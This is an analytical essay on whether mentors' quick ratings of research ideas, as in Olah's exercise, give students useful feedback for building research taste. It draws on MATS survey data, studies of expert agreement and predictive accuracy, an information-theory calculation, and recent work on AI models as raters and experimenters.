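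One reason is that MATS asked how well scholars could "independently iterate on research direction", which measures how well someone steers a project already under way. A 5 meant that they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. Mentors usually shaped the choice of project, and some assigned a topic, so many scholars had little practice at what Olah calls taste. One scholar wrote that they would have done far less valuable work without their mentor's advice on directions. Good advice improves the project, but the scholar may still be relying on the mentor's taste when the programme ends.

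There was also no comparison group. Among the scholars, 24% expected that without MATS they would have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% that they would have done it with a mentor. Many of them would probably have felt more capable after ten weeks of that research too. Ratings from applicants who narrowly missed a place would have given a rough idea of how much of the gain came from MATS.

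Self-ratings can also change when ability doesn't. People who have just spent ten weeks on a demanding programme have reason to believe they improved. But they may also have learned how much better the experts are and rated themselves lower, which MATS gives as one explanation for the fall in some scholars' ratings of their depth or breadth. The true gain in taste could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.35 points.

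Halfway through the programme, mentors gave their scholars an average of 7.2 for taste, but a single round of ratings can't show improvement. The mentors had also picked these scholars from a large pool, so the scholars may have had much of this ability from the start. Researchers have since recruited raters through MATS to study whether experts agree about which research ideas are good. That study bears more directly on whether a mentor's scores are worth learning from.

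Nanda has now worked with about sixty MATS scholars. According to MATS's description for its Winter 2027 cohort, he chooses problems by asking what stands between where the field is now and where it needs to be when AI reaches human-level generality, then picking the parts that researchers can study on today's models. His scholars therefore get an explicit rule for choosing problems as well as his verdicts on particular ideas. Neither this description nor the review of the 2023–24 programme mentions Olah's note, so neither shows that MATS assigns it, though Nanda or another mentor may well recommend it privately.

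## Whether ratings of research ideas are reliable feedback

Olah's rating exercise assumes that an experienced researcher's score is useful evidence about an idea, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 test that assumption. None tested the exercise itself by giving students a mentor's ratings and checking whether they then chose better problems. The closest evidence on training is MATS scholars' ratings of their own taste, which had no comparison group.

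### Whether experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals, which first required finding out how well people can. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from MATS and the research centre Constellation. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). After scoring alone, the four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This is close to Olah's exercise, except that the partners were peers instead of a mentor and a student.

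Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking one researcher's preference between two proposals and checking how often the two researchers in the other pair shared it. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

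Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, but that compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Among confident judgements, about a fifth of the total, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. That rise is based on roughly sixty comparisons, more than half of them from one researcher, so it could easily be chance. Researchers could also change their stated confidence during the discussion. Some of the gain may therefore come from people learning which opinions to hold less firmly, which would still be useful to a student.

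When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's first score with their partner's, agreement was 57%, compared with 59% for the first scores alone. This is weak evidence that a conversation adds something that averaging in a partner's score doesn't.

Even a large difference between two scores may not be trustworthy feedback for a student. Before discussion, agreement was 46% among confident judgements with a gap of two points or more. After discussion, such a gap raised agreement among confident judgements to 83%, though on only 18 comparisons.

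There are reasons to think a good mentor would do better than this. Nearly three quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3, partly because the model had already filtered out its weaker proposals. A student's list probably contains some hopeless ideas that any mentor would catch. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their speciality. One LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But a mentor who rates thirty ideas in an hour or two spends even less time on each.

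### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was different empirical expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise to new situations. These disagreements are the best candidates for the small experiment that Olah suggested in his interview. A student can ask the mentor what result would change their mind, and then look for it.

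Another 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. No experiment will settle a dispute like this, so the student needs to find out the mentor's weights and decide whether to adopt them. Asking for separate scores on the three qualities would help. The student could then accept the mentor's view of how tractable a project is without also accepting how much weight the mentor gives to tractability.

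In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A mentor and student can clear up such misunderstandings in a minute if they notice them. Olah's procedure makes some of them hard to notice, because he tells the student to think over each surprising score and raise only those they still disagree with. A student who respects the mentor can probably invent a reason for a low score that came from a misreading. It may be worth asking the mentor to restate an idea in a sentence before scoring it.

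In another 9%, one researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work. The student then learns of a paper to read, which is useful whether or not they pursue the idea.

### Whether ratings predict results

Raters can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked ratings against what happened when people carried the ideas out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some by human experts and some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experts had scored them from 1 to 10 in an earlier study. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and wrote short papers. A new group of 58 experts then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

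| | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before execution | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall score after execution | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Expected effectiveness before execution | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness after execution | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Correlation between the two overall scores | 0.16 | −0.09 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the early scores ranked the ideas perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. Both figures are close to 0. With so few ideas, though, the true correlation for human ideas could plausibly be as high as 0.5, and the later scores are also opinions, from four or five reviewers per project. Given this study, quick ratings are unlikely to predict results well, but they might predict them moderately.

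Raters can share a mistake, as they did with the AI ideas. Experts rated these higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although that reversal was too small to rule out chance. More scores from the same kind of expert wouldn't have fixed this. Si and colleagues found that the early reviewers often assumed a method would work and scored how exciting it would be if it did. A student could avoid this by asking the mentor for two numbers, the chance that the idea works and its value if it does.

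In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts a narrower question with a clearer answer: which of two methods from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests in the field. For each of five topics, five experts judged six to twelve pairs of methods, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority picked the better method in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified afterwards using the same pairs, raised accuracy to only 60%.

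The experts mostly disagreed with each other, much like the researchers in TASTE, rather than agreeing on wrong answers. They sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The task was also harder in one respect than rating a student's list, because both methods in each pair had been good enough for someone to publish or use as a baseline. It left out the importance of the problem, which is a large part of what a mentor's score is for.

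### How accurate a mentor needs to be

Olah is betting that many poor judgements can be more useful than a few good ones. A calculation with made-up accuracies shows when this is true. Suppose half of all ideas are good, each verdict labels one idea good or bad, and errors are independent. A verdict that is right with probability *p* gives 1 − H(*p*) bits of information, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). A verdict that is always right gives one bit.

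| Invented source of feedback | Verdicts a year | Accuracy | Bits per verdict | Bits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | 3 | 90% | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| A fairly good mentor | 50 | 65% | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| A mentor barely better than chance | 50 | 53% | 0.0026 | 0.13 |

Fifty ratings from the fairly good mentor provide about twice as much information as a year of finished projects. Fifty from the other mentor provide less than a tenth as much as the projects, and the student would need about 600 to match them. The difference is so large because the information in a verdict grows roughly with the square of its margin over 50%. A margin of fifteen points is five times a margin of three, so it carries about twenty-five times the information. Fifty ratings match the three projects when the mentor's accuracy is just over 60%.

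The 53% in this table is an assumed accuracy, unrelated to the 53% agreement in TASTE. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, which would be just enough. But even if all these assumptions hold, the sampling error in TASTE is large enough that the researchers' accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to about 70%. Nobody can yet say whether a typical mentor is above or below the break-even point.

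Assuming independent errors can also overstate how reliable mentors' ratings are, because collecting more ratings doesn't average out a consistent bias. Mentors who share a bias also agree more, so a second opinion from the same community may make the student more confident without making them more accurate.

### AI as the rater

An AI model could rate hundreds of ideas without taking up anyone's time. Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of TASTE's 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would match 77%. That figure is much higher than the agreement on all judgements because the final test contains only pairs that one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models judged them alone. One of TASTE's authors accepted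 on LessWrong that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

Fable 5 matched 69% of preferences between proposals written for different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised the 31% to 47%. The model seems to have favored proposals that answered the question directly, although it was instructed not to. A student who wants a model to compare several approaches to one problem may get better answers by leaving out the problem statement.

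These scores date from August 2026, so they exclude newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In other recent tests, models' judgement still seems to lag behind their technical skill. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation non-profit METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on the group's own tasks. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), fourteen somewhat older models averaged about 51% when choosing between two paths in a research task.

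Training helps on some of these tasks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and let it search older papers. It then picked the better method in 64.4% of the pairs that the experts had judged and in 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set. It also scored 63.6% on pairs involving unpublished ideas from Si's project, but there were only 33 of these, too few to be sure it beat guessing. The model learned from results, so it could in principle be right where a whole field is wrong.

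Other researchers have trained models on the field's reactions to research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations as the training signal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead proposes using records of what journals published and how prestigious those journals were. Such a model could quickly predict for a student how well an idea would be received. It would be a poor guide for anyone following Olah's advice to look for ideas that the field undervalues, because it was trained on that field's judgments.

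### Cheaper experiments

AI also affects Olah's stated reason for wanting ratings, which was that trying an idea takes months. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America, that length doubled every four months in METR's original results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast but are getting harder to measure.

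AI models can already propose and test small experiments far faster than a doctoral student can. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents attempted all of them, with at most 45 minutes of computing each, and delivered results for 412. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new. Each model had also ranked its proposals in advance, but Kanke couldn't show that its top-ranked proposal was better than the first one it wrote down. When experiments take so little computing, a student can run them all without ranking them first.

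Models are better at choosing experiments once someone has given them a problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight machine learning tasks, and an AI coder ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. These tasks had a quick, reliable score. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the computing efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop.

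The effect on research as a whole is smaller than these figures suggest. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. If a student's own work also doubled in speed, they would finish six projects a year instead of three. With the invented accuracies above, six projects would provide 3.2 bits a year, almost exactly what fifty ratings from the fairly good mentor provide.

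Olah's premise is therefore weakening in fields where experiments run on a computer and produce a score. A student in one of these fields can now settle many disagreements with a mentor by running the experiment the same day, and should probably save the mentor's time for questions that no quick experiment can answer, mainly whether a problem is worth solving. Feedback on that question is as slow as it was in 2021, and Olah is still waiting to learn whether interpretability was worth pursuing.
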